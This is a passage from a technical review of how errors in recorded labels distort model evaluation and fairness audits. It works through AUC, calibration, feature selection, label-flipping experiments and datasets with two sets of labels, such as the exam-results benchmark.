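Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, warns that the size and direction of the distortion depend on the kind of error in the reference labels. In Foody's simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss could get a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary of all four cells of the confusion matrix that some researchers recommend in every field. Errors that are random within each class couldn't produce that result, because such a classifier's coefficient would stay near zero.

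In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) measured this inflation on real spinal scans. They trained a model to outline the bones and discs of the neck, and scored its outlines with the Dice coefficient, an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. The model's outlines for 76 test scans scored 0.897 against outlines that experts had drawn or corrected, and 0.973 against outlines from a second model. Both models had learned partly from the same expert outlines, and Juni and colleagues attribute the difference of 0.076 to mistakes the models share. The makers of the dataset had labelled about 60% of its scans in much the same way, with a model trained on the expert-labelled scans, so anyone who tests a similar model on those labels is likely to overestimate its performance.

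The extreme case is the oracle test's perfect predictor of the recorded label. On the 1,000 people, its measured accuracy would be 1.00, and its predictions would match the true label for 910 people (91%), compared with 87% for the first classifier. But it finds only 210 of the 300 people who are truly positive, while the first classifier finds 240. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid missing sick patients would therefore prefer the first classifier, despite its lower accuracy.

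### AUC

AUC can also err in either direction. Suppose again that no true negative has a positive label. Let *R* be the probability that a recorded positive scores higher than a true negative, *U* the same probability for an unrecorded positive, and *C* the probability that a recorded positive scores higher than an unrecorded one. Then

true AUC = (1 − ρ+) × *R* + ρ+ × *U*

measured AUC = (1 − β) × *R* + β × *C*.

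If errors are random within the class, *R* and *U* both equal the true AUC, *C* is one half, and the second line becomes the constant-rate formula. Otherwise, *C* can be far from one half. The figures below keep the true AUC at 0.90 and the unrecorded share at 30%, and assume bell-shaped score distributions:

| Unrecorded positives | *R* | *U* | *C* | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
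| Mostly low-scoring | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Mostly high-scoring | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

If the positives wrongly recorded as negatives are mostly people with low model scores, the remaining recorded positives mostly have high scores. The mislabeled people do little to lower the measured AUC, because low scores are what the model should give to negatives. These errors can therefore raise the measured AUC above its true value, whereas errors that are random within each class can only move a useful model's AUC toward 0.5.

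### False and hidden gaps between groups

Unequal error rates can create a false AUC gap between groups, just as unequal prevalence can, even if errors are random within each class of each group. Suppose that a model has a true AUC of 0.85 in two groups, and that 30% of each group is truly positive. One group has perfect labels, so its measured AUC is 0.85. In the other, 40% of positives go unrecorded. Its contamination share β is then 0.12/0.82 = 0.146, and

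measured AUC = 0.854 × 0.85 + 0.073 = 0.799.

An auditor would see a five-point gap and might conclude that the model serves the second group worse. A developer who believed this might then retrain the model, even though the fault is in the records.

Label errors can also hide a real gap. Suppose the model's true AUC is 0.80 for the accurately labelled group and 0.85 for the under-recorded group. The measured values are then 0.80 and 0.799, so the audit finds almost no difference. If the accurately labelled group's true AUC were 0.83, the audit would find a gap of about three points in that group's favour, although its true AUC is lower.

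The direction can change again if the errors also depend on the person. For example, the first classifier might perform equally well in two groups of 1,000 people, one with perfect labels and one whose records omit the 60 positives that the model misses and 30 that it detects. The measured false negative rate would be 20% in the accurately labelled group and zero in the other. An audit for equal error rates would therefore show a gap between the groups, although the true rate is 20% in both.

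In the image experiment in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, label errors made the gap between men and women look too large in two cases and too small in a third. The researchers shrank the outlines on a share of the women's faces in a dataset, left the men's alone, and measured how well a trained model's outlines overlapped with the labels. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the measured gap was 11.4 points and the true gap 5.5. With three-quarters shrunk, the measured gap fell to 10.0 while the true gap rose to 17.0. When they enlarged half of the outlines instead, the measured gap was 8.28 points and the true gap 1.65. A developer who tried to close the measured gap could therefore have made the true gap worse.

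*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that biased machine-made labels distorted the measured differences between age groups, which it calls the "biased ruler" effect. It also found that training on those labels worsened the model's own bias.

Labels can also change an audit's result by changing its statistical power. Juni and colleagues ran 63 tests on their neck scans for differences by sex, race and age. None was significant against the expert outlines, but 11 were significant against the machine-made outlines, all of them for age. The age gap was smaller against the machine-made outlines, at 0.6 points rather than 2.7. But the spread of scores within each age group was also smaller, by a factor of four, because the two models agreed so closely, and this made a tiny gap easy to detect. The researchers consider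 the age difference real but too small to matter clinically, and recommend that auditors report the size of a gap as well as its significance.

### When the best model by AUC is still the best

Constant error rates distort AUC but preserve the order of models. Whether the order survives more complicated errors depends on how each person's recorded risk relates to their true risk. The earlier equation for recorded risk still holds, with error rates that now vary from person to person:

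recorded risk = (1 − ρ+(*x*) − ρ−(*x*)) × *r* + ρ−(*x*),

where *x* stands for the person's characteristics and *r* for the true risk. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, asked when a model that does well on such labels also does well on the true ones.

If a person's label is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is truly positive or truly negative, and this chance, ρ(*x*), is always below one half, then the recorded risk is above 50% exactly when the true risk is. The most accurate possible classifier is therefore the same for the recorded and true labels. A model that falls slightly short of the best measured accuracy also falls only slightly short of the best true accuracy, unless ρ(*x*) is close to one half for some people.

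As with purely random errors, this protects only decisions made at a risk of 50%. For any other threshold, the matching recorded risk now differs from person to person. ADNEX's 10% threshold corresponds to a recorded risk of 14% for a patient whose label has a 5% chance of being wrong and 26% for one whose label has a 20% chance, so no single threshold on the recorded risk is right for both. For the same reason, balanced accuracy loses the protection it has under constant error rates.

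AUC depends on order, so the recorded risk has to rise whenever the true risk does. Menon and colleagues prove that it will if ρ+ and ρ− add up to less than 1 for everyone and three conditions hold:

- The error rates depend on a person's characteristics only through a score that ranks people in the order of their true risk.
- Both error rates are highest for the hard cases, those with a true risk near 50%, and never increase as the risk moves away from 50% in either direction.
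- The difference ρ+ − ρ− never increases as the risk rises.

All three conditions hold if human annotators make more mistakes on borderline cases and are equally likely to err in either direction. Without the last condition, the order can fail. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, gives counterexamples. In an example of this type, half of the true negatives with a true risk below 50% are wrongly labeled positive, and every other label is right. A person with a true risk of 40% then has a recorded risk of 70%, while a person with a true risk of 60% has a recorded risk of 60%.

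Under the three conditions, the ranking with the highest possible measured AUC also has the highest possible true AUC. The paper also gives an upper bound on how much true AUC an imperfect ranking loses. Suppose that 30% of people are truly positive, 21% are recorded as positive, no negatives are mislabelled and nobody's missed-positive rate is above 40%. A model two points below the best possible measured AUC is then at most 2.6 points below the best possible true AUC.

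This is a weaker guarantee than the one for constant error rates, because two imperfect models can still change places. Imagine three equally common kinds of patient, with true risks of 10%, 40% and 65%. The records omit 40% of the positives among the first two kinds and 10% among the third, which satisfies the conditions and gives recorded risks of 6%, 24% and 58.5%. Three models rank the patients as follows:

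| Ranking | True AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 10% patients placed above 40% patients | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 40% patients placed above 65% patients | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The correct order scores highest on both measures, but a developer choosing between the other two would pick the worse one. Developers nearly always compare imperfect models, so the guarantee is most useful to those with enough data and a flexible enough model to get close to the best ranking.

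Errors that depend on group usually break the first condition, because two people with the same true risk can have different error rates. Suppose the records are complete for one group but omit 40% of the positives in another. A person in the under-recorded group with a true risk of 50% has a recorded risk of 30%. A person in the group with complete records with a true risk of 35% has a recorded risk of 35% and ranks higher. Recorded risk still ranks people correctly within each group, but not across groups.

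When outcomes are under-recorded in one group, using group membership can raise a model's measured AUC while lowering its true AUC. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and in each group half the people have a true risk of 35% and half have a true risk of 50%. A model that ignores group and ranks people by true risk has a true AUC of 0.58 and a measured AUC of 0.57. A model that ranks people by recorded risk puts everyone in the fully recorded group above everyone in the under-recorded group. Its true AUC is 0.54, but its measured AUC is 0.63.

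A model can reproduce label errors that depend on the group only if its inputs reveal who belongs to which group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested this by training disease classifiers on medical images with labels that under-diagnosed one group, then scoring them on clean labels. Performance did not fall significantly where a model could tell the groups apart with an AUC below 0.9. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, performance fell more for the under-diagnosed group. Removing the group column from the data may therefore achieve little if the other inputs still identify the group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a similar result for models that read applications. The more a numerical summary of the text reveals an applicant's sex, the more likely the model is to inherit a bias in the labels.

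### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Group membership is an example of a feature that improves a model's predictions of the record but worsens its predictions of the target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens in general. The title refers to the common advice to give a model all available data, on the grounds that useful features will help and useless ones will do no harm.

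They compare two models trained on the recorded label Y. The simple model uses a set of features X and predicts *s*, the average of Y among people with the same X. The complex model also uses a further feature Z and predicts *c*, the average of Y among people with the same X and Z. Their theorem gives the difference between the two models' mean squared errors when the yardstick is the intended target Y\*:

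E[(*c* − Y\*)²] − E[(*s* − Y\*)²] = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(*c*, Y\* | X)].

If the result is positive, the extra feature has made the predictions of Y\* worse. The first two terms on the right sum to the feature's benefit for predicting the record, which is never negative. This benefit counts against the complex model because a feature that predicts the record well changes the predictions a lot, and those changes add error unless they track Y\*. The covariance in the last term measures how well they track it. Among people with the same X, the covariance is positive if those with higher predictions also tend to have higher values of Y\*.

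With perfect labels, the covariance equals the benefit, so the right-hand side is minus the benefit and the extra feature cannot make the predictions worse. The same holds if the record equals the target plus noise that is unrelated to any feature. But if the covariance is zero or negative, any feature that changes the predictions makes them worse. In the example with two groups, people with the same true risk differ in their records but not in their average outcomes, so the covariance is zero and adding group membership only makes the predictions worse.

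A corollary gives a simpler rule for a single feature that raises or lowers the prediction by a fixed amount per unit. An analyst should leave the feature out if, among people alike on the other features, it is positively related to the record and negatively related to the target, or the reverse. The analyst can check the relation to the record in the data, but usually has to infer the relation to the target from an assumption about how the records arose.

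#### The policing example

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the rule with arrests. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person living there probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. That person is therefore less likely than the other to offend in future. But the same policing makes a future arrest more likely, so a model trained on arrests will give that person a higher score because of the neighbourhood.

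Their simulation makes this exact. A neighbourhood's level of policing affects arrests with strength *a* and behaviour with strength *b*. Behaviour affects arrests with strength *g*, and *d* measures how far a person's past behaviour carries over into the future. The simple model predicts future arrests from past arrests, and the complex model also uses the neighbourhood. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in a preprint of the same title that policing is always positively related to future arrests among people with the same past arrests. Its relation to future behaviour, when *b* is zero, is

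covariance = −*a* × *g* × *d*.

They set *a*, *g* and *d* to 0.4, which makes this −0.064, compared with +0.310 for future arrests. The complex model predicts arrests better than the simple model at every value of *b*, but the simple model predicts behaviour better when *b* is small.

The opposite-sign rule is sufficient but not necessary. With these settings, the covariance with future behaviour turns positive once *b* exceeds about 0.09, so the rule no longer applies, yet by the theorem the simple model still has the lower squared error until *b* reaches about 0.37. Between these values, the neighbourhood carries some correct information about behaviour, but a model trained on arrests gives it too much weight.

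#### Simulated reoffending, scored by AUC

The researchers then turned to real records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained both models to predict rearrest. The simple one used age and the number of past arrests, and the complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who actually reoffended, they simulated it, giving each person a probability of

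1 / (1 + e^−*v*), where *v* = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + *k* × (1 if heavily policed, otherwise 0).

The number *k* sets the assumed difference in reoffending between heavily policed districts and other districts, for people of the same age with the same arrest record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the formula gives a 43% chance of reoffending outside the heavily policed districts. Inside them, the chance is 31% if *k* is −0.5 and 55% if *k* is +0.5.

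The simple model had the higher AUC for simulated reoffending when *k* was negative, and the complex model did when *k* was sufficiently positive. The theorem covers squared error, and the exercise shows the same pattern for AUC. The exercise doesn't show which model the county should use, because the rearrest records are the same whatever the value of *k*. It does reduce the choice to whether, among people with the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed districts are more or less likely to reoffend, which criminologists can debate.

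#### The health data

For their last test, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had a measure of the target. They used a synthetic version of patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released after studying a health algorithm that predicted cost instead of medical need. Their two models also predicted future cost. The complex model used 150 features covering demographics, current health and past spending, while the simple model used only the 128 that describe current health.

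The researchers ranked patients by each model's predictions, simulated enrolling the top-ranked patients in a care programme, and counted how many of them had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the simple model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients. Past spending predicts future spending well, but it partly reflects access to care, and white patients tend to cost more than equally sick Black patients. Without past spending as an input, the simple model predicted cost from illness, which brought its ranking closer to need.

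The simple model did better although it used the same flawed label and less information. An analyst with only the cost data could not have confirmed this, because adding features generally improves predictions of cost, so a test against cost would probably favour the 150-feature model. The researchers suggest collecting better labels for a small sample of people when labelling everyone would cost too much. This sample may be too small to train a model but large enough to show which features to leave out.

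## Experiments that add label errors to data

Few datasets contain both the recorded label and the intended target, so researchers often make a second set of labels. They take an existing dataset, treat its labels as true, and change some of them in one group, for example by relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners. They then train a model on the altered labels and score it on test cases twice, using the unaltered labels to get true performance and labels altered in the same way to get measured performance. In these experiments the errors also affect what the model learns, whereas the formulas in the last two sections mostly took the model as given.

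### What flipped labels do to a trained model

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added label errors to seven datasets popular in fairness research. In each dataset they chose a disadvantaged group and relabelled 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of its positive training cases as negative. A positive label is the one that helps the person: a high income, a job, good credit, no new offence, or a visible disease that a doctor could treat. They trained each model ten times and scored it on unaltered test labels. The table shows average sensitivity for five of the datasets. The last column gives the AUC of a separate model that predicts a person's group from the other features.

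| Dataset and disadvantaged group | None flipped | 20% | 80% | 100% | Other group, none → 100% | AUC for guessing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (1994 US census, income), women | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 1.00 |
| German credit, aged 25 or under | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.79 |
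| Folktables (US census survey, employment), non-white people | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.83 → 0.75 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.85 → 0.22 | 0.69 |

In the Adult data, flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels to negative cut the share of high-earning women the model identified from 53% to 40%. Flipping all of those labels cut the share to 5%, while the share for men hardly changed. Balanced accuracy over everyone fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so a developer who checked only that number would have seen little wrong.

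In the COMPAS data, sensitivity fell sharply in both groups. The gap between them narrowed from 17 points with no labels flipped to 15 points with all of them flipped, so an audit for equal sensitivity would have shown a slight improvement.

Ceccon and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the features reveal about group membership, which also mattered in the medical-image experiment in the previous section. A model that can't tell the groups apart gives lower scores to everyone who resembles the mislabelled people. When the researchers removed the most revealing features from Adult and Folktables one at a time, the gap grew more slowly as they flipped more labels. Removing these features is not necessarily a cure, because a small gap can also mean that the harm has spread to the other group, as with COMPAS.

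The same researchers compared label bias with underrepresentation, a more familiar worry. Discarding 80% of the women in the Adult training data left women's sensitivity at 0.53. Discarding all of them lowered it to 0.41, about as much as flipping a fifth of the positive labels did. In most of the other datasets, removing the disadvantaged group from training made little difference to the sensitivity gap.

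They also suggest that when a group has even weak label bias, leaving it out of the training data may serve it better, but the evidence is thin. With 20% of labels flipped, leaving the group out narrowed the sensitivity gap in six of eight comparisons, but only one improvement was larger than its standard deviation. That improvement was for unmarried people in the Adult data, where leaving the group out had narrowed the gap even with unaltered labels. Their advice to use scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups to test models before using it to train them is better supported.

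#### Data bias profiles

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a "data bias profile", a short numerical description of a dataset that needs no better labels. It contains three figures:

- *Representation difference* is the advantaged group's share of the dataset minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- *Proxy strength* is the AUC for guessing group membership, as in the table above.
- *Separation difference*, the figure meant to reveal label bias, is the average of two AUC gaps. One is the AUC within the advantaged group minus the AUC within the disadvantaged group. The other compares pairs drawn from different groups: how often an advantaged positive outscores a disadvantaged negative, minus how often a disadvantaged positive outscores an advantaged negative.

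When the researchers flipped labels in both the training and test data, the separation difference rose in nearly every dataset, though only slightly in COMPAS. A dataset's profile may also help predict whether dropping a feature will make the model fairer. Adult, with marital status as the group, had strong proxies and a high separation difference, and dropping the most revealing feature greatly reduced the model's unfairness. Folktables scored low on both, and dropping a feature barely changed the model's unfairness.

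The profile has no threshold for how much bias is too much, and Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased labels from a real difference between groups. The profile could also change in the wrong direction. If the unrecorded positives are mostly people with low scores, the group's measured AUC goes up, as the previous section showed, and the separation difference goes down.

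### When fairness seems to cost accuracy

Many papers report a trade-off in which making a classifier fairer makes it less accurate. Those papers usually calculate accuracy from the same labels that made the classifier unfair. Imagine two groups of 100 job applicants, with 50 qualified people in each. The records are right for the first group but mark 20 of the second group's qualified people as unqualified:

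| Classifier | Selected from each group | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | 50 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Also selects the 20 mislabelled people | 50 and 50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Selects 20 unqualified people instead | 50 and 50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The second classifier is fairer and more accurate than the first, but on the records it looks as if fairness has cost ten points.

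In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) compared an ordinary classifier with three that push the two groups' selection rates together. They used fully simulated data and a version of the COMPAS data in which they treated the two-year recidivism labels as true and then added biased ones. The fairer classifiers sometimes did worse than the ordinary one when scored on the biased labels, but they did better when scored on the unaltered labels, and their lead grew as the researchers added more label bias.

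The result depends on Wick and colleagues' explicit assumption that both groups have the same share of positives on the true labels. The original COMPAS labels don't satisfy this, so the researchers dropped cases until they did. On the unadjusted data, equalising selection rates at first reduced true accuracy and improved it only once label bias was severe. Whether fairness reduces accuracy in a real case therefore depends on how much the groups truly differ and how biased the labels are, and the recorded labels alone are not enough to determine either.

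Equal selection rates can also mislead a developer when the training sample is skewed. In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues held label bias at 20% and made positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data. Two of the fair classifiers equalised selection rates on that sample and then favoured the protected group on the test data. The third equalised rates on a large, unskewed set of unlabelled cases, and its selection rates stayed almost equal.

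The third classifier in the table selects equal shares and has the same measured accuracy as the second, yet it is the worst of the three. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), who set out to explain Wick's findings mathematically in *How to be fair?*, illustrate the problem with the health algorithm that used cost as its label. Equalising the groups' rates is not enough, because the correction has to reach the right patients. Their theory assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's true label and group, so recorded risk still ranks people correctly within each group. Selecting more people from the under-recorded group therefore tends to reach those most likely to be qualified. If the errors cluster among certain members of the group, that ranking may be wrong too.

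### Why more data can make matters worse

Collecting more data is a common response to an unfair model. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) tested this response using active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases a developer should pay to have labelled next. Three of the paper's five selection strategies were designed to reduce gaps between groups.

Li and colleagues reversed the usual design by treating the recorded Adult income labels as biased and simulating a target, such as the income people deserve for their skills. To create this target, they switched randomly chosen women from negative to positive until women's positive rate equalled men's. They started with ten labelled people and added up to 200 more. Measured against the recorded labels, the model was more accurate for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as the data grew, but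 measured against the simulated target, it was less accurate for women, and the gap widened.

The model appears accurate for women when scored against the recorded labels, because about nine in ten women have the same label, which is easy to predict. A strategy that targets whichever group has the lower measured accuracy would therefore collect more data on men. Picking the cases the model was least certain about looked like the fairest of the five strategies on the recorded labels but was the least fair on the simulated target.

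Part of this result comes from the experiment's design. To equalise the rates, Li and colleagues had to switch the labels of more than a fifth of the women labelled negative. They chose these women at random, so the features could not be used to identify them. Even an ideal classifier would get most of them wrong, so some of the gap against women would appear however well the developer chose the data.

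Their other experiment is stronger evidence because real people made the errors. It used 1,471 tweets that 170 crowd workers had rated as offensive or not, with about ten workers per tweet. The researchers took the true labels from an earlier project whose workers were told to judge tweets in context. They took each tweet's biased label from whichever of its workers had the largest accuracy gap between tweets in African American English and other tweets. As the training data grew, the measured gap shrank toward zero while the true gap, which disadvantaged African American English, widened. As the researchers say, choosing the most biased worker for each tweet makes this a worst case, but milder systematic errors don't average out with more data either.

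### Fairness constraints as a remedy

A developer who suspects label bias but has no better labels could require the model to meet a fairness criterion. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when this recovers the best classifier. Their main result concerns equal opportunity, which requires the same sensitivity in both groups. Among the classifiers that meet this requirement on the recorded labels, the developer picks the one that disagrees least often with those labels.

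In their model, the best classifier selects the same share of each group and is wrong about the same share η of each, with its mistakes scattered at random. The disadvantaged group makes up a share *r* of the population, and a share ρ+ of its true positives have negative labels, also at random. If the data have no other fault and are plentiful, their conditions simplify to

1 − 2η > 2 × *r* × ρ+ × (1 − η).

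Suppose that the best classifier is wrong about 10% of people. Without the constraint, training fails to recover this classifier once ρ+ passes 44%. Most of the people it would select from the disadvantaged group then have negative labels, so rejecting the whole group gives the fewest errors against the recorded labels. With the constraint, training recovers the best classifier at any ρ+ up to 89% if the group is half of the population, and at any ρ+ below 100% if the group is a third.

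The constraint works for two reasons. First, random flips remove the same proportion of the positives the best classifier finds as of those it misses, so its recorded sensitivity is still correct and it still satisfies the constraint. Second, rejecting the whole disadvantaged group would now require rejecting everyone else too, which adds many recorded errors.

The equalised odds test, which checks whether error rates are equal across groups, gives the wrong result in this setting. When 30% of positives went unrecorded at random in the example of 1,000 people, the first classifier's measured sensitivity stayed correct, but its measured false positive rate rose from 10% to 18%. If that happens in only one group, a classifier whose true error rates are equal across groups fails the test.

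Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, asked a slightly different question. A lender sets a score threshold for each group so that a fairness criterion holds on biased data. Does the criterion still hold on the true labels? They considered two kinds of random error:

| Criterion | Qualified people in the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | Unqualified people in the advantaged group labelled qualified |
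|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | holds | holds |
| Equal sensitivity | holds | generally fails |
| Equal false positive rates | fails | holds |
| Equalised odds | generally fails | generally fails |

Label errors don't affect a fairness criterion if they leave the data it uses unchanged. Randomly mislabeling qualified people as unqualified doesn't change what the remaining recorded positives look like, so sensitivity is unaffected, but it mixes qualified people into the recorded negatives. Mislabeling unqualified people as qualified mixes them into the recorded positives. Neither type of error affects demographic parity, because it doesn't use labels.

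Blum and Stangl list demographic parity as a failure, but their counterexample deletes positive cases from the disadvantaged group instead of mislabelling them, which changes the share of the group that the best classifier selects. Flipping labels doesn't change that share, so in their model the best classifier still satisfies demographic parity.

A fairness criterion that still holds despite label errors doesn't guarantee good decisions. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that when the records understate the disadvantaged group's qualifications, a lender that must meet any of the first three criteria sets higher thresholds for both groups. Under demographic parity or equal sensitivity, the lender also earns no more than with correct data, and usually less. When few people in the disadvantaged group qualify, demographic parity raises that group's threshold faster than equal sensitivity does.

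They tested this on FICO credit scores, treating the published repayment rates as true and lowering those of Black borrowers. Demographic parity and equal sensitivity still held, but the gap in false positive rates grew from under 0.01 to about 0.04. Even at fairly low error rates, a lender with no fairness constraint would have rejected every Black applicant, while each of the constraints prevented this. Tests on the Adult and German credit data mostly agreed with the theory, except that equal sensitivity still held despite errors in the German data's advantaged group. This was apparently because that group has few unqualified people to mislabel and its sensitivity was already close to the maximum.

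### Reweighting

Another remedy leaves the labels as they are and changes how much each one counts. Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion and that the recorded labels are as close to them as a given amount of bias allows. For demographic parity with one disadvantaged group, the procedure is:

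1. Give every training case the same weight and train a classifier.
2. Measure how far the group's rate of positive predictions falls short of the overall rate.
3. Increase a number λ, which starts at zero, in proportion to the shortfall (or reduce it if the rate is too high).
4. Within the group, give cases with positive labels the weight *e*^λ / (1 + *e*^λ) and cases with negative labels the weight 1 / (1 + *e*^λ). Everyone else keeps a weight of one half.
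5. Retrain the classifier with the new weights and return to step 2. Jiang and Nachum ran 100 rounds.

If λ reaches 1, a positive label in the group has a weight of 0.73 and a negative one 0.27. The classifier then learns, for everyone in the group, odds of a positive outcome that are *e*^λ times the recorded odds.

Randomly unrecorded positives distort the odds differently. If 40% of the group's positives go unrecorded, true risks of 50% and 90% become recorded risks of 30% and 54%. Weights that bring the first back to 50% bring the second only to 73%. A reweighted classifier can therefore have the correct decision boundary and still give wrong probabilities.

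Jiang and Nachum tested the reweighting method on images of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2" and scored the classifiers on correct labels. Ordinary training reached 88.2% accuracy, reweighting reached 97.0%, and training on the correct labels reached 97.9%. The test was favourable because they gave the method the true share of 2s, 10%, as its target, and nobody has an equivalent figure for the share of defendants who reoffend.

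They also ran the method on five standard fairness datasets, but could score it only against the datasets' own labels. On Adult, reweighting almost eliminated the difference in selection rates but raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. If the labels are biased in the way the method assumes, some of those extra errors are correct predictions, but the experiment cannot show how many.

Blum and Stangl prove that a simpler reweighting, which matches the groups' recorded shares of positives, recovers the best classifier when label flips are the only fault. It can fail if the group's positives and negatives are also missing from the data at different rates. Suppose a group has 60 true positives and 180 true negatives, so a quarter are positive, the same share as everyone else. The dataset omits two-thirds of the negatives, and half of the positives have negative labels. It then contains 30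 recorded positives among 120 people, which is still a quarter. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, although half of the group's positives are mislabelled. An equal-opportunity constraint can still recover the best classifier from such data, under a longer version of the condition above.

### Calibration fails where equal sensitivity survives

Label errors that don't affect tests of equal sensitivity still distort calibration, a common requirement for risk scores. Suppose again that 40% of positives go unrecorded at random in one group and none in the other. A developer adjusts the scores until, in each group, 30% of people with a score of 0.30 are recorded as positive. By the earlier equation for recorded risk, the true rate at that score is 30% in the fully recorded group and 50% in the other.

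The more closely the developer calibrates the model to the records, the more closely its scores reproduce the records' errors, which leaves it miscalibrated on the true outcomes. A model with correct scores would fail the same audit because it would seem to overpredict risk for the under-recorded group. Random errors of this kind preserve calibration across groups only if ρ+, the share of true positives recorded as negatives, is the same in both groups, and even then the scores are too low for everyone.

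### What the design takes for granted

The labels used as the truth in these experiments are often ones that other researchers consider biased. Ceccon and colleagues and Liao and Naghizadeh treat the Adult income labels as correct, while Li and colleagues treat the same labels as biased. The COMPAS labels, which both Wick and Ceccon use as the truth, record rearrests. The chest X-ray labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports. Ceccon and colleagues say in a footnote that they call their test data "unbiased" only in the sense that they added no bias to it. In the unaltered X-ray data, the sensitivities for men and women are nearly equal, at 0.46 and 0.44, but they were measured against the software's labels. If radiologists miss more disease in women, the true sensitivities could be further apart.

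The experimenters also choose which labels to flip, usually at random among one group's positives. The good results for equal opportunity depend on that choice. If one group's records omitted the same positives that the model misses, as in the previous section's example, the constraint would reject a model that truly served both groups equally well. Flipping labels at random shows how much damage a known error would do and whether a remedy can repair it. To find out which errors real records contain, researchers need cases that someone has labelled twice.

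## Studies that compare two sets of labels for the same cases

When each case has both a recorded label and a better one, a researcher can score a model against both without assuming values for ρ+ and ρ−. Real errors also test remedies more fairly than simulated ones. In *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, Lenders (2024) points out that researchers who simulate bias are likely to give it the form their own remedy assumes, which makes the remedy look better than it is.

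Datasets with two sets of labels for the same cases are rare because the better labels are usually unavailable. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, report that no realistic dataset before theirs had both a fair and a biased version of its labels, so researchers simulated such data.

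### Exam results and guesses about them

Lenders and Calders used a public dataset of 856 high-school students, half of them girls, that recorded whether each student passed an exam. They treated the result as the fair label because every student had the chance to sit the exam and teachers usually mark to set criteria. They then recruited people online to guess how the students had done. Each participant saw eight short profiles, with names that revealed the students' sex, and ranked them by expected performance. Some participants first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school.

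To get a biased label, Lenders changed the result to "fail" for the two students each participant ranked lowest and to "pass" for the two ranked highest, leaving the middle four alone. About a fifth of the labels ended up wrong:

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 84% | 81% |
| Labelled as passing | 76% | 58% |
| Passed but labelled as failing (ρ+) | 15% | 30% |
| Failed but labelled as passing (ρ−) | 25% | 9% |

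Within each sex, the errors varied with students' habits. Students who studied for less than two hours made up 32% of the dataset but 59% of those wrongly labelled as failing. Among the 191 heaviest drinkers, 148 of whom were boys, participants' rankings led to 37% of the girls and 34% of the boys being wrongly labelled as failing, so there was little sign of bias against boys within that group. Part of the overall bias against boys therefore came from assumptions about habits more common among boys, which a simulation that flips boys' labels at random would not reproduce.

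Lenders trained models on the biased labels and tested four fairness methods. Two of them, one that relabels training cases and one that repeatedly reweights errors, looked effective on biased test labels. When tested against the exam results, they brought boys' and girls' predicted pass rates closer together but were less accurate than models with no fairness method. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because the methods predicted passes for more boys but did not identify the boys who had actually passed. A method that compares each student's label with those of similar students did better, especially when combined with logistic regression.

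*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used the same dataset to compare ten fairness methods at different strengths. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels tended to do worse on the exam results. Wick and colleagues had found the same pattern in simulations, but the label errors in this dataset were made by people.

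The dataset makes that result easier to get, though. Only 67% of students pass under the biased labels, but 83% passed the exam. A rule that passed everyone would be 83% accurate on the exam results and would treat boys and girls identically, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from passing more students of any kind. The dataset also has only 856 students, so chance alone can easily move an accuracy near 80% by a point or two. Defrance and colleagues describe datasets with two labels as "rare and often small".

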